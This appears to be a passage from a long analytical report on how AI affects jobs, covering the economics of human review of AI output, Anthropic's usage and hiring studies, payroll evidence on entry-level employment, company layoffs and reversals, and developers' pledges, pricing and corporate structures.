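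The experts were not allowed to use AI to design experiments, so TasteVal doesn't show how an expert and Opus 5.5 would do together. A laboratory could buy 32 attempts by Opus 5.5 for the cost of one by an expert, so an expert who spent the same time working with the model would have to help more than 31 extra attempts by the model would. An hour of advice, at the $119 that Jaffe and Sherburn assume, costs less than half as much as one attempt by the model, and a single warning that a result is noise could be worth that. If so, experts would still have a role, but one expert could advise on dozens of projects.

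### The cost of attentive oversight

In all these trials, people knew that researchers were studying them, and most worked on only a handful of cases. Someone who checks AI output all day has less reason to be careful. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School showed that giving checkers a reason to be careful gets more expensive as the AI improves. They call this result the human-AI contracting paradox, and Knowledge at Wharton summarises it in *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

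Suppose a careful check costs a reviewer $1 worth of effort and catches every error. The firm can't observe effort, so it pays a bonus for each case that turns out to be correct. A reviewer who approves everything unread still collects the bonus whenever the AI is right. If the AI is wrong with probability p, care raises the reviewer's expected pay by only p times the bonus, so the bonus has to be at least:

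bonus = $1 / p

At an error rate of 10 percent, the bonus is $10. At 1 percent it is $100, and the firm must pay it on virtually every case to catch one error in a hundred. More elaborate schemes may slow this increase, but *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that if pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of keeping people attentive still grows without limit as errors become rarer.

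Their solution is to plant errors. If the firm deliberately corrupts the AI's answer in 5 percent of cases and pays $20 for each planted error that a reviewer catches, a careful check earns $1 on average, however reliable the AI is. This makes attention affordable, but it can't make real errors more common:

| AI error rate | Pay per case with an accuracy bonus | Pay per case with planted errors | Pay per real error caught, with planted errors |
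|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | $1 | About $11 |
| 1% | $100 | $1 | About $105 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1 | About $1,050 |

Planted errors keep reviewers from being lazy, but only if reviewers can't tell them from real errors. The firm still has to decide whether reviewing is worthwhile.

The theory assumes that a firm can pay a bonus but cannot impose a fine. A doctor who could lose a licence over a missed error has a strong reason to check for errors without the hospital paying $1,000 a case. This may be why oversight is easier to sustain in licensed professions than in a call centre, though doctors will want higher pay for the risk if even careful checking misses some errors.

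Knowledge at Wharton adds that a firm may respond by delaying better AI, choosing a less reliable system that keeps people alert, or dropping the reviewer and accepting occasional failures. A competitor that drops the reviewer saves the wages. A developer could do more for reviewers by making failures predictable. If an AI errs in 1 percent of cases, but always within a flagged 5 percent, reviewers need to check only the flagged cases. At $1 per check, finding each error then costs $5 instead of $100. This makes the reviewer's work worth paying for, but reduces the amount of it to a twentieth.

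### Effects that short trials miss

People in these trials brought skills that they had acquired by working without AI. *The Institutional Window* (2026) presents a model in which people lose skill on cases the AI handles and regain it by working on cases where the AI fails. To keep their skill constant, people must work on this share of all cases themselves:

share = γ / (φπ + γ)

Here π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast people learn from failures and γ is how fast unused skill fades. If learning is ten times as fast as fading, people have to work on half of all cases when the AI fails in one case out of ten, and on 91 percent when it fails in one out of a hundred. The paper's estimate for radiology is above nine in ten. These rates are assumptions more than measurements, and the result would weaken if people learned nearly as much from checking correct answers. Still, a hospital that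 followed the rule would give up most of the savings it had hoped for, and if it didn't follow the rule, its radiologists might after some years no longer catch the errors they were employed to catch. A trial that lasts an afternoon would not detect this decline and would overstate what people add.

Trials may also understate the value people add beside AI. Researchers usually give the person and the AI the same task and fix the order in which they work, while a firm can reorganise the whole job so that people spend their time on what the AI cannot do. Business records and interviews are better evidence of such reorganisation.

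The more serious difficulty is that models keep improving. The best published GDPval score rose from about 50 percent to 85 percent in well under a year, and Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the leading models' efficiency at choosing experiments has doubled every three months since December 2025. People do not improve nearly that fast. When a person and a model work together, a better model helps the pair too, but the person's share of the result tends to shrink. A trial that finds people adding value today is therefore weak evidence that they will next year, while a finding that they already add nothing is more likely to hold up.

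### What buyers will pay for a person

Customers may want a person even when the AI does the work equally well. In six experiments published in 2023, C. Blaine Horton, Michael White and Sheena Iyengar showed nearly 3,000 people art with labels crediting it to a human or an AI. People thought less of the art labeled as AI-made, even when they could not tell the two kinds apart. They also rated art lower when they believed a person had made it with an AI, so AI-assisted products may face the same bias. But rating a picture doesn't require spending money, and people who say they value human work may still buy a cheaper AI print.

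Customers' purchases show that the preference for people can be strong. In a field experiment published in 2019, Xueming Luo and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to sales calls from a worker or a chatbot. When the chatbot didn't identify itself, it sold as much as the company's proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it said at the start that it was a machine, purchases fell by almost 80 percent. Customers evidently objected to the machine rather than its service, so the human callers' advantage depended on the company disclosing the chatbot. A rule requiring disclosure could protect such jobs more than a better assistant would.

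In a 2025 experiment, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel worked with a recruitment firm that was interviewing about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. Some applicants could choose between a human interviewer and an AI voice agent, and 78 percent of those applicants chose the AI. They were seeking work rather than buying a service, and human recruiters still made the hiring decisions, but the applicants were making a real choice with something at stake.

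None of these experiments measured how much customers would pay to deal with a person. In the support-centre example, where a mistake cost $20, an AI-assisted worker cost $4 more per case than an AI agent. To find out whether callers would pay enough to keep that worker employed, a company would have to let them choose between the AI agent for free and a person for $4.

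## How businesses use AI and what happens to their jobs

Outside a trial, a customer firm can also decide not to hire the person. AI developers have detailed records of how customers use their products, but they can't see who is out of work as a result. Payroll companies can see who has a job, but they usually can't tell whether AI was a factor.

### How Anthropic classifies conversations

Since February 2025 Anthropic has published the Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models. An AI model reads a sample of anonymised conversations and sorts them into five types. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) counts two of the types as automation. In a "directive" conversation, the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. In a "feedback loop", the user also hands over the task but comments on the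 result as needed. In the other three types, which count as augmentation, the user asks for an explanation, works through a task with Claude, or asks Claude to check the user's own work.

The first report classified 57 percent of conversations as augmentation. Anthropic (2026) later restated that figure as 56 percent, and the share has changed since.

| Data from | Where people used Claude | Augmentation | Automation |
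|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Claude.ai | 56% | 41% |
| August 2025 | Claude.ai | 47% | 49% |
| August 2025 | Business programming interface | At most 23% | 77% |
| November 2025 | Claude.ai | 52% | 45% |

Automation overtook augmentation on Claude.ai in August and fell behind again three months later, but neither change deserves much weight. Appel and colleagues classified the August conversations with a newer model than they had used before. When they repeated the exercise with the older model, the automated share was 45 percent instead of 49, a difference as large as the change over the next three months. Automation had risen since January by either measure, but each kind made up roughly half of the conversations throughout the year.

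The 77 percent figure comes from a different way of using Claude, the programming interface (API), through which a company's own software sends requests to the model and collects the answers. These exchanges tend to look automated because no person is there to ask a follow-up question. But if a support centre's software uses Claude to draft a reply, and an agent rewrites the draft before sending it, the request would probably count as automation even though the agent still does the task. The figure shows that companies build Claude into automatic processes, particularly for coding and office administration, but not how many of those processes run without people.

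Neither figure measures the number of jobs. Suppose an agency has ten translators who each work through five documents a day with Claude, correcting it line by line. All 50 conversations count as augmentation. If the tool doubles the translators' speed and the agency keeps only five of them, there are still 50 conversations a day, all counted as augmentation. The classification also includes many conversations that aren't for work. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that about 35 percent of conversations in its chat and office products were personal on weekdays, and just under half at weekends.

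The job at risk may not be the user's. In a survey accompanying the June report, 27 percent of users said AI saved them money on services they would otherwise have had to buy. A shop owner who goes through ten drafts of a leaflet with Claude is augmenting their own work, but may also be automating work they would otherwise have paid a copywriter to do.

### How much the product's design matters

For the June report, Anthropic also compared what people made using Claude Code with what they made using the chat application and Cowork, which it treated as one group. Claude Code is an agent built for programmers, though people use it for other work too, and Cowork handles office tasks. A classifier rated how much Claude decided for itself in each conversation, on a scale from 1 to 5.

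Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork for 26 of 31 kinds of output. The average gap was 0.37 points. About two-thirds of it arose because people delegated more when producing the same thing, and the rest came from a different mix of outputs. Blog posts and articles show the greater delegation most clearly. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced one had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt.

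Anthropic concluded that this gap probably has more to do with the product than the model. The model might matter because people delegate more to one they trust, and Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of model, served 54 percent of Claude Code sessions and only 10 percent of the other conversations. But a gap of 0.26 points remained when Anthropic compared only conversations that ran on Sonnet, a cheaper model.

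The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion, because people choose which product they use. Someone who wants a finished article may open Claude Code, while someone who wants to discuss every paragraph may open a chat. To isolate the effect of design, Anthropic would have to assign products at random, or change one product and follow the same users. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as memory across conversations, may have encouraged the return to augmentation in November 2025, but it didn't test that either.

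Still, the comparison suggests that a model's ability isn't the only thing that determines how much people leave to it. A developer has some freedom to design for human involvement without weakening its model, especially where users have no strong preference and go along with whatever the product makes easy. But a user who is tired of answering Claude's questions can switch to Claude Code or a rival's agent, and an employer can switch a whole department.

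The June survey linked the answers of about 9,700 people to samples of their Claude sessions. Those who delegated most were the most optimistic about how AI would affect their pay, job security and chances of finding another job. They were also more likely to say that AI was making their skills more valuable. This may be because people who are enthusiastic about AI delegate more, although the result hardly changed when Anthropic controlled for how long people had been using Claude.

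The optimism makes sense for people who delegate. Respondents worried much more about others than about themselves. Only 10 percent thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, but over a third put the chance that a junior colleague would lose theirs above 60 percent. The sample leans heavily toward people with work to delegate. Managers made up 23 percent of it, compared with 7 percent of American employment, and programmers and other computing workers made up another 30 percent. Only 12 percent of respondents were women, who tended to use Claude more collaboratively.

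When Anthropic asked people what they hoped the economy would look like in ten years, over half described working with AI on something meaningful or having a career that still mattered. Just over half hoped that AI would take over the tedious parts of their jobs. Many people therefore want AI products that assist them as well as ones that automate tasks, but their employers do most of the buying.

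### What customers pay for

Appel and colleagues also found "weak price sensitivity" among businesses that were API customers. The tasks these businesses ran most often tended to cost more than the ones they ran less often. They think the model's capabilities and the value of automating a task matter more to businesses than the price.

This was a comparison of different tasks, not an experiment with prices, so it doesn't show what a customer would do if the price of the same task rose, let alone if a rival offered it for less. Some tasks cost more than others partly because they involve more text, and a long piece of code can be worth far more to a company than a sorted email.

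The finding is still plausible, because AI is often cheap compared with labour. Raising the price of the $1 support agent by a fifth would add only 20 cents a case, which few customers would notice. A developer therefore can't help workers much by raising its agents' prices slightly. But if its models are better than its rivals', it can charge more and use the extra profit to fund restraint elsewhere in its business. Restraint that makes the product less capable is harder to sustain, because these customers seem to be paying for capability.

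### Fewer hires, few layoffs

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), published in November, deals more directly with jobs. It draws on 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude, from start-ups built around AI to century-old manufacturers, law firms and trucking companies. The researchers chose the companies for variety, so the results do not describe the economy as a whole, as Faisal (2026) points out in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*.

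Two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI. Only two described anyone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed, and about a third came from companies not replacing people who resigned. One company that uses an agent to check documents against its approval rules cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90 percent. A smaller number of companies said they were hiring more because of AI.

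Yet most companies weren't using AI mainly to save money. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, reports that among uses with a clear benefit, 55 percent raised the company's output and 19 percent cut its costs. Only 7 percent benefited employees directly. One executive found that staff were hiding the ten hours a week AI saved them so they could walk their dogs.

A company can produce more while hiring less. Like the firm that drafts wills, it needs fewer people if its sales grow more slowly than output per worker, even if it bought the software in order to grow. The companies in the study mostly compared their hiring with what they would have planned without AI, so many may still be expanding.

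Such comparisons are hard to check. One start-up said it would need four times as many employees without AI. If it has 25 people, that means 75 lost jobs only if the business would have grown as large without AI. It might instead have found a quarter as many customers, or never have opened and hired nobody. The reviewer example is more convincing because the company had a plan and changed it.

The small number of layoffs is less reassuring than it looks. Nine of the companies had cut outsourced work such as software development, customer service and legal services, so workers at contractors, often abroad, may have lost jobs that were never counted among the customer's own. Anthropic also interviewed people who still had jobs, at companies that had chosen to buy its product, and as the vendor it has an interest in finding that the product doesn't cause layoffs. Neely makes a similar point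 about the sample but notes that the finding matches what ServiceNow, a business software company, told investors in October, which was that greater efficiency means it does not have to hire as many people.

Managers prefer to adjust staffing by not opening vacancies, because this requires no announcement or severance pay. It also makes the loss harder to see, since nobody can identify the reviewer who would have been hired. The harm falls mainly on people who are starting out. One company decided it could do without junior analysts because its executives could now query the database themselves. Neely objects that juniors learn what to question in the results by writing and defending such queries.

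Some law firms in the study are trying to keep that kind of learning by having junior and senior lawyers review AI drafts together, so that the juniors acquire the judgement they used to get from writing drafts themselves. These firms are AI customers deliberately preserving a human role, and they have a business reason to do so, since they will need senior lawyers in ten years. But they bear the cost of the training now, and competitors that skip it can hire the trained lawyers away later.

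The companies got the most value from AI by reorganising work. Some gave one employee responsibility for a whole process. Others moved people to work the models couldn't do, such as reviewing code or making strategic decisions, which had become bottlenecks because everything else had sped up. This helps developers of assisted products, since customers will pay for tools that make such workers more effective. But the number of workers could still fall, because one person who runs a whole process may be doing what three people did before.

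### Anthropic's own staff

Anthropic also studied itself in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which combined personnel records with data on what the company's AI agents did. According to *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026), the study also used calendars, the scorecards that managers fill in after job interviews, and conversations with 17 employees.

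By August 2026 the agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. In *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that junior people have fallen from 27 to 9 percent of technical hires, and from 21 to 14 percent of technical staff since early 2025.

The number of open junior positions at Anthropic has fallen sharply since December 2025, so the company seems to want fewer beginners. The smaller junior share of its hiring alone would not show this, because Anthropic has been growing fast and a smaller share of more hires can be the same number of people. A company that hires 100 technical staff of whom 27 percent are junior takes on 27 juniors, as does one that hires 300 of whom 9 percent are junior.

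The ratio of hours may also overstate how much the agents work, because they spent 80 percent of their session time waiting for a person to respond. If the six hours include that waiting, they contain little more than one hour of actual work. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits what the agents can produce. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write, and the share of sessions that employees devote to managing agents has risen from 10 to 22 percent.

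People at Anthropic therefore still have plenty to do. A team that used to write short texts for the company's website now writes instructions and tests for Claude, which took over the original job this spring. Employees who had been there for at least a year were 50 percent more likely to change departments in any given month than in 2025. Moving people is much easier in a company expanding this quickly than in one with flat sales, which would have fewer places to put them.

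Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) reports that researchers who spoke to the *Guardian* questioned the motives behind the study, since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and benefits if investors believe that its agents do the work of employees. That is a fair reason to discount the productivity claims. The hiring figures are a bit more credible, because they come from personnel records and Anthropic gains little goodwill by admitting that it hires fewer young people. But they describe an extreme case, since Anthropic's employees get its newest models first, at cost, and know more about using them than almost anyone.

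### Payroll records

The best-known independent evidence comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who analysed records from the American payroll company ADP in 2025. They found that since companies began to adopt AI widely, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 percent in the occupations most exposed to it, relative to less exposed ones (Fortune, 2025). Older workers in the same occupations did not see the same decline. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, has published the series up to 2026 for occupations such as customer service, and the gap between young and older workers remains.

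Brynjolfsson and his co-authors also used the Economic Index's classification, and found that entry-level employment fell in occupations where people mostly used Claude to automate tasks, but not in those where they mostly used it to augment their work. So the share of automated conversations may help predict where jobs disappear, although it doesn't measure employment. This is the most encouraging result for a developer that hopes to protect jobs by building products that assist workers. But the occupations also differ in other ways. Junior programmers, for example, may do work that is easy to hand over to AI, in which case they would have lost jobs whatever kind of product developers built.

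The timing is a problem for the theory that AI caused the decline. SIEPR notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out on 30 November that year, so hardly any employer can have changed its hiring in 2022 because of it. But interest rates were rising sharply, and technology companies were starting to lay off staff they had hired during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors tried to account for this by comparing workers within the same firm and by excluding technology companies, and they still found the decline. These checks remove shocks that affect a whole firm equally, but a firm short of money may still cut its junior programmers before its junior accountants.

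The charts also follow the same firms for five years. This makes the comparison cleaner but leaves out new companies, where some young people may have gone to work instead.

Later studies have found mixed effects. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to administrative records, and found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours. Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger used job postings to identify American firms that had adopted generative AI, and found that junior employment at those firms fell relative to other firms, mainly because they hired fewer people and not because more people left. The two results are compatible if employers keep their current staff but hire fewer new people, which is also what Anthropic's customers described. The Danish data also come from a period when models were much weaker.

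In March 2026, Anthropic's economists compared the tasks language models could in theory help with to what people were observed using Claude for. In computing and mathematical occupations, the models could in theory help with 94 percent of tasks, but observed use covered only 33 percent, TechInformed reports. The economists found no systematic rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI, but they did find tentative signs that employers had slowed their hiring of people aged 22 to 25. According to Switzer, an Australian business site, the economists cautioned that the young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs, found work in other occupations or gone back to studying.

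In July 2026 Peter McCrory, one of those economists, still saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market as a whole, according to Fortune (2026). Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June. An effect limited to people under 26 in some occupations would barely change that number, and a graduate who never gets a first job in software may still count as employed if they work in a shop. The slowdown in entry-level hiring looks real in several data sets, but it is much less certain how much of it AI caused.

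### Companies that announced replacement

Some companies have said openly that AI is replacing their staff. American employers blamed AI for 54,836 job cuts in 2025, or 5 percent of the total, and for about 10 percent of cuts in February 2026, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas cited by longform.social. Employers may overstate AI's role, since adopting AI sounds better to investors than having hired too many people.

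A Harvard Business Review investigation, summarised in AI Agent Store's *This Weekly Update* (2026), found that companies were laying people off because of what they expected AI to do, not because it was already doing the work. The payments company Block may be an example. It halved its workforce in early 2026 while its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, described a shift to an "intelligence-native" model. The cut shows how much Dorsey expects from AI, but not that AI was already doing half the work.

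Klarna, a Swedish payments company, went further than most in using AI in place of staff, then partly changed course. In early 2024 it announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents, and it had largely stopped hiring. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human, and these recruits handled the work the assistant did badly. It kept the assistant, which by late 2025 was doing the work of more than 850 agents, by the company's count.

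Commonwealth Bank of Australia had a clearer failure. In July 2025 it tried to make 45 call-centre workers redundant, saying that a voice bot had reduced the number of calls. Their union said calls were increasing, and within weeks the bank apologised and let the workers stay. Salesforce has reported no such reversal. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in 2025 that AI agents had let it reduce its support staff from about 9,000 to 5,000, and the company said it had moved hundreds of them to other departments. Salesforce sells AI agents for customer service, so the announcement also promoted its own product.

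Both reversals fit the arithmetic of the support-centre example. A company replaces its workers because it believes mistakes will cost it little, finds out that they cost more, and brings some people back for the cases where mistakes matter. Firms therefore have a reason to preserve certain human roles even if no developer encourages them to. But that reason may not last, since the agents that disappointed Klarna in 2025 were much weaker than those on sale now. The known reversals are also a poor sample, because failed replacements are more likely to make the news than successful ones.

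Switzer reports that WiseTech Global, an Australian maker of logistics software, plans to cut about 2,000 jobs over two years, shrinking product development and customer service by up to half.

### Whether firms that augment will win

Jan-Emmanuel De Neve, Jeff Hancock and Kate Niederhoffer argued in April 2026 that companies that use AI to augment their workers will win in the long run. If they are right, competition poses little threat to a developer whose products assist workers, because its customers will outgrow companies that automate.

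ChatGPT was less than three and a half years old by then, so nobody could have measured long-run effects. A proper test would follow similar firms for years and compare the profits and survival of those that augment with those that automate. Successful firms can better afford to keep and train people, so the test would also have to account for the possibility that augmentation is as much a result of success as a cause.

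In a 2025 survey of 1,150 American office workers by Hancock, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 40 percent said they had received "workslop" in the past month. The researchers use the word for AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to sort it out, which took nearly two hours each time. The companies in Anthropic's interviews had the same problem. Employees at one company called such work "Claude grenades", and gave the example of seven pages of generated instructions that a colleague had sent to the IT team.

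This is good evidence that careless use of AI is expensive, but it doesn't favour augmentation over automation. Workslop comes from employees who use AI to help with their work. A company could respond by training them to use AI better, as an advocate of augmentation would advise, or by removing them from the process.

The interviews offer more direct support, since companies said they gained most when they reorganised roles around AI. But this is the managers' own impression, and the researchers didn't compare the companies' profits. It also doesn't show how reorganising roles affects the number of jobs. Many of the same companies were hiring less, so a firm could augment all its employees, beat its rivals and still offer fewer people a first job.

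## What AI developers have promised and what binds them

A few developers have said publicly that they want people to keep a part in the work their models do. They can express this in several ways, some much more binding than others. A developer can adopt or drop a slogan at will. Product design affects users as soon as the product ships, but the developer may undo it in the next release. Terms of use are a contract with customers. A price list can tie a developer's income to the number of people its customers employ, and a company's legal form determines who can overrule its managers and who can sue them. So far, most commitments to human roles are slogans, backed by some product design.

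### Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. In July 2026 the company set out its mission in *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, the fullest case any developer has made for keeping people involved. The company wants to build AI that "extends human will and judgment".

The company takes its main argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who thought central planning failed because useful knowledge is scattered among the people doing the work. A shopkeeper who rearranges the shelves uses knowledge that keeps changing and that an outsider can't easily see. An AI system that copied this knowledge once and replaced the shopkeeper would soon be out of date. The company makes an exception for fields like chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed and nobody holds hidden knowledge.

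This argument doesn't cover a lot of ordinary work. A support centre often has written rules and recordings of every call, so much of what its workers know is already available to a machine. Thinking Machines Lab also accepts automation: "What a machine does reliably on its own, it should do." On that principle, a person keeps a role only until a machine can fill it reliably, so the company could keep its word even if the number of human roles shrank every year.

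The pledge also protects customer firms more clearly than their employees. Suppose an insurer trains a model on the decisions of its 50 best claims assessors. The insurer owns the model, so rivals don't benefit from what its assessors know, which is what the insurer wants. But it may then need only ten assessors to supply fresh decisions and handle unusual claims. Hayek's argument explains why the insurer would keep those ten, but gives it no reason to keep the other 40.

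Some of the company's products fit the mission well. Its first, Tinker, is a platform for training and adapting large models that handles the difficult work of running the training across many chips, according to Contrary Research's *Thinking Machines Lab*. The early users the company named were mostly university research groups, so they provide little evidence of Tinker's effect on jobs. AllMind's *Mira Murati’s Startup Unveils Interaction Models for Real-Time Human-AI Collaboration* reports that the company has also previewed a model that collaborates live through audio, video and text. A person can interrupt such a model halfway through a task instead of waiting for the result.

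Thinking Machines Lab's first general-purpose model looks more like other developers' models. *Inkling* (2026) describes training it for agent work and coding as well as for images and audio. In one demonstration, a person contributes only a single prompt, from which Inkling builds a job-application website, and an agent then fills in the form from a saved profile. In another, Inkling plans, runs and evaluates its own further training. None of this breaks the pledge, since the company says that human judgement needs strong models.

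Thinking Machines Lab released its model Inkling under the Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone can download it, modify it and sell the result. NVIDIA (2026), which also hosts the model, lists agents, coding assistants and chatbots among its intended uses. The lab has given up the power to stop customers from building autonomous products on Inkling because it thinks a handful of companies should not decide what AI does. However, a developer that leaves this choice to its users can't guarantee that they will keep people in the work.

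Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the company had broken its promise, because the promise sets no target. The company objects that the usual measure of progress, the length of the software tasks a model can finish alone, ignores what people and machines achieve together. But it also says that a developer alone can't measure this joint achievement, and it leaves each customer to judge.

Investors do not seem to have valued the company less because of its mission. 董, in *前OpenAI CTO的首款AI大模型*, puts its valuation at $12 billion after a first funding round of $2 billion. In 2026 The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported talks at a valuation of at least $40 billion, and Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, put the new money at $5 billion to $6 billion. Nvidia sells chips and profits whether AI assists people or replaces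 them, so its interest is weak evidence of support for the mission. The company has had more trouble keeping staff. Стаценко, in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*, reports that a third of the team had left by November, some of them for Meta, though nothing suggests that they objected to the pledge.

The pledge may be easy to keep because it is also a sales strategy. Thinking Machines Lab argues that a company selling one model to everybody gains by absorbing what makes each customer distinctive, while a company selling customisation gains when customers stay distinctive. Other companies have the same commercial reason to sell customisation, and 董 notes that OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft already offer ways to customise models.

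### OpenAI, Microsoft and two start-ups

OpenAI's 2018 charter promises to ensure that AGI benefits everyone. It defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, so the company could keep its promise even if few people had jobs, as long as everyone shared in the wealth.

OpenAI has set target dates for automating its own research, but none of the promises about human roles has one. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, set the goal of an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had met the first goal.

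Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, wrote in November 2025 that the company was pursuing a "humanist superintelligence" that would always work in the service of people. Three months later he told the *Financial Times* that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants and other office workers within 12 to 18 months. Both statements can be true, because a machine can serve a client by doing the lawyer's job. Microsoft calls its assistant Copilot, which suggests that a person is in control, but the company also sells tools for building agents that work on their own.

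Two start-ups have come closer to promising that people will keep their economic value. Luke Drago's company, Workshop Labs, is building the personally owned models that he recommends. Humans& wants AI to help people work with one another. The *New York Times* reported in January 2026 that Humans& had raised $480 million at a $4.48 billion valuation. Andi Peng, a founder who had left Anthropic, told the newspaper that building models to work alone for hours had never been Peng's motivation.

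| Developer | Promise | Could outsiders see a breach? | Who could enforce it? | Visible cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | AI that extends human judgement | Hardly, since it set no target | Murati, who reportedly has the deciding vote on the board | None |
| OpenAI | AGI that benefits everyone | Only in extreme cases | Its board, which a non-profit foundation appoints | None for human roles, which it did not promise to keep |
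| Microsoft | AI that serves people | Hardly | Its board and shareholders | None |
| Workshop Labs | People own models of their own knowledge | Yes, if it took control of those models | Its owners, and customers where a contract says so | Not public |
| Humans& | AI that helps people work together | Partly, from its products | Its board and investors | Not public |

Becker's test measures a preference by the income someone gives up for it. By that test, these companies have shown very little preference for preserving human roles so far, partly because they have had few chances to do so. A start-up without a popular autonomous product loses no income by not selling one, and Humans& may even have attracted money because it sounded different from its rivals. The promise will mean more if one of these companies develops an agent that large employers want and then refuses to sell it to them.

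### Contracts and prices

Some terms of use already preserve human roles. In 2025, Anthropic's usage policy required a qualified professional to review Claude's output in fields such as law, medicine and insurance before it reached consumers. OpenAI barred customers from offering tailored legal or medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement. Both companies wrote these rules to prevent harm, but the rules also protect lawyers' jobs more than any of the mission statements do.

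Rules that require human review are hard to enforce. A developer can see the question and the model's answer, but not whether a lawyer read the answer before it went out. One lawyer might approve a thousand answers a day without reading them. The developer can also rewrite the rules whenever it likes, and it will have less reason to keep them if better models make fewer mistakes.

A developer could go further and forbid customers to dismiss workers whose tasks its product takes over. To enforce this, it would need to know why each worker left, and customers would be reluctant to share their personnel files. The ban also wouldn't address the main effect that Anthropic's customers described, which was that they hired fewer people. They seldom laid anyone off.

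Prices are much easier to observe. When Microsoft launched its Copilot for office software, it charged $30 a month for each user. Intercom, which sells customer service software, has charged $0.99 for each query that its AI agent resolves. In the support-centre example, a worker settles four cases an hour, or about 640 a month:

| | Per-user price | Per-result price |
|---|---|---|
| Who settles the 640 cases | Worker with an assistant | Agent alone |
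| Developer's monthly revenue | $30 | $634 |
| Worker's monthly pay | $3,520 | None |

A developer that charges per user loses $30 a month when a customer cuts a job, so it has some reason to want people employed. But at these prices, it would earn 21 times as much by selling an agent that did the whole job. The employer would also save money if the agent's mistakes cost little.

A much higher per-user price would give the developer more revenue to lose when a job is cut, but it would also make each worker more expensive to employ. A $30 fee adds less than 1 percent to the cost of this worker, and a $600 fee would add 17 percent. Charging per user can therefore discourage a developer from automating jobs while encouraging its customers to cut them. Charging per result at least rewards accuracy, because the developer earns nothing from the cases its agent fails to settle.

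### What public-benefit status allows

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must consider the people affected by the company's conduct as well as its stockholders, and must also pursue a stated purpose. In its October 2026 filing, Anthropic states its purpose as responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

Workers who lose their jobs to Claude are presumably among the people the company's conduct affects, so the directors may count their losses, but they only have to weigh them against everything else. They could decide that cheaper medicine and software matter more, or that the company should automate as much as possible and give money to the people it displaces. They could also hold back a profitable agent to protect jobs. Public-benefit status makes any of these decisions easier to defend, but it doesn't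 require the directors to choose any of them.

The company's stated purpose is broad and has changed before. Willison (2026) found that its 2021 documents described the purpose as "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions replaced this with humanity's long-term benefit. Someone might have argued that social improvement includes paid work, although the 2021 wording did not mention jobs either.

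Few people could enforce the duty, because under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, only stockholders can sue over how the directors balance competing interests. In a listed company, they must own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A dismissed call-centre worker could not sue. A union pension fund could buy enough shares to do so, but it would probably lose, because the law protects almost any informed decision by directors who have no conflict of interest.

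Public benefit corporation status is more useful for resisting a takeover. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis explains that even if Twitter's directors had distrusted Elon Musk, his offer was too high for them to refuse without breaching their duties to shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation can consider more than the price. This addresses Alchian and Kessel's worry that someone will buy a company that sacrifices profit and run it for profit instead.

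Anthropic's voting structure gives it further protection. The Anthropic filing describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of the board. The seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds a special share with 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters. Neither the trust's shares nor the founders' special share carries a right to profits. Mowshowitz points out that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

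Outside shareholders therefore can't easily force Anthropic to automate more, but the people who control it haven't promised to limit automation. The company wants its trustees to know about AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but does not mention experience of labour or employment.

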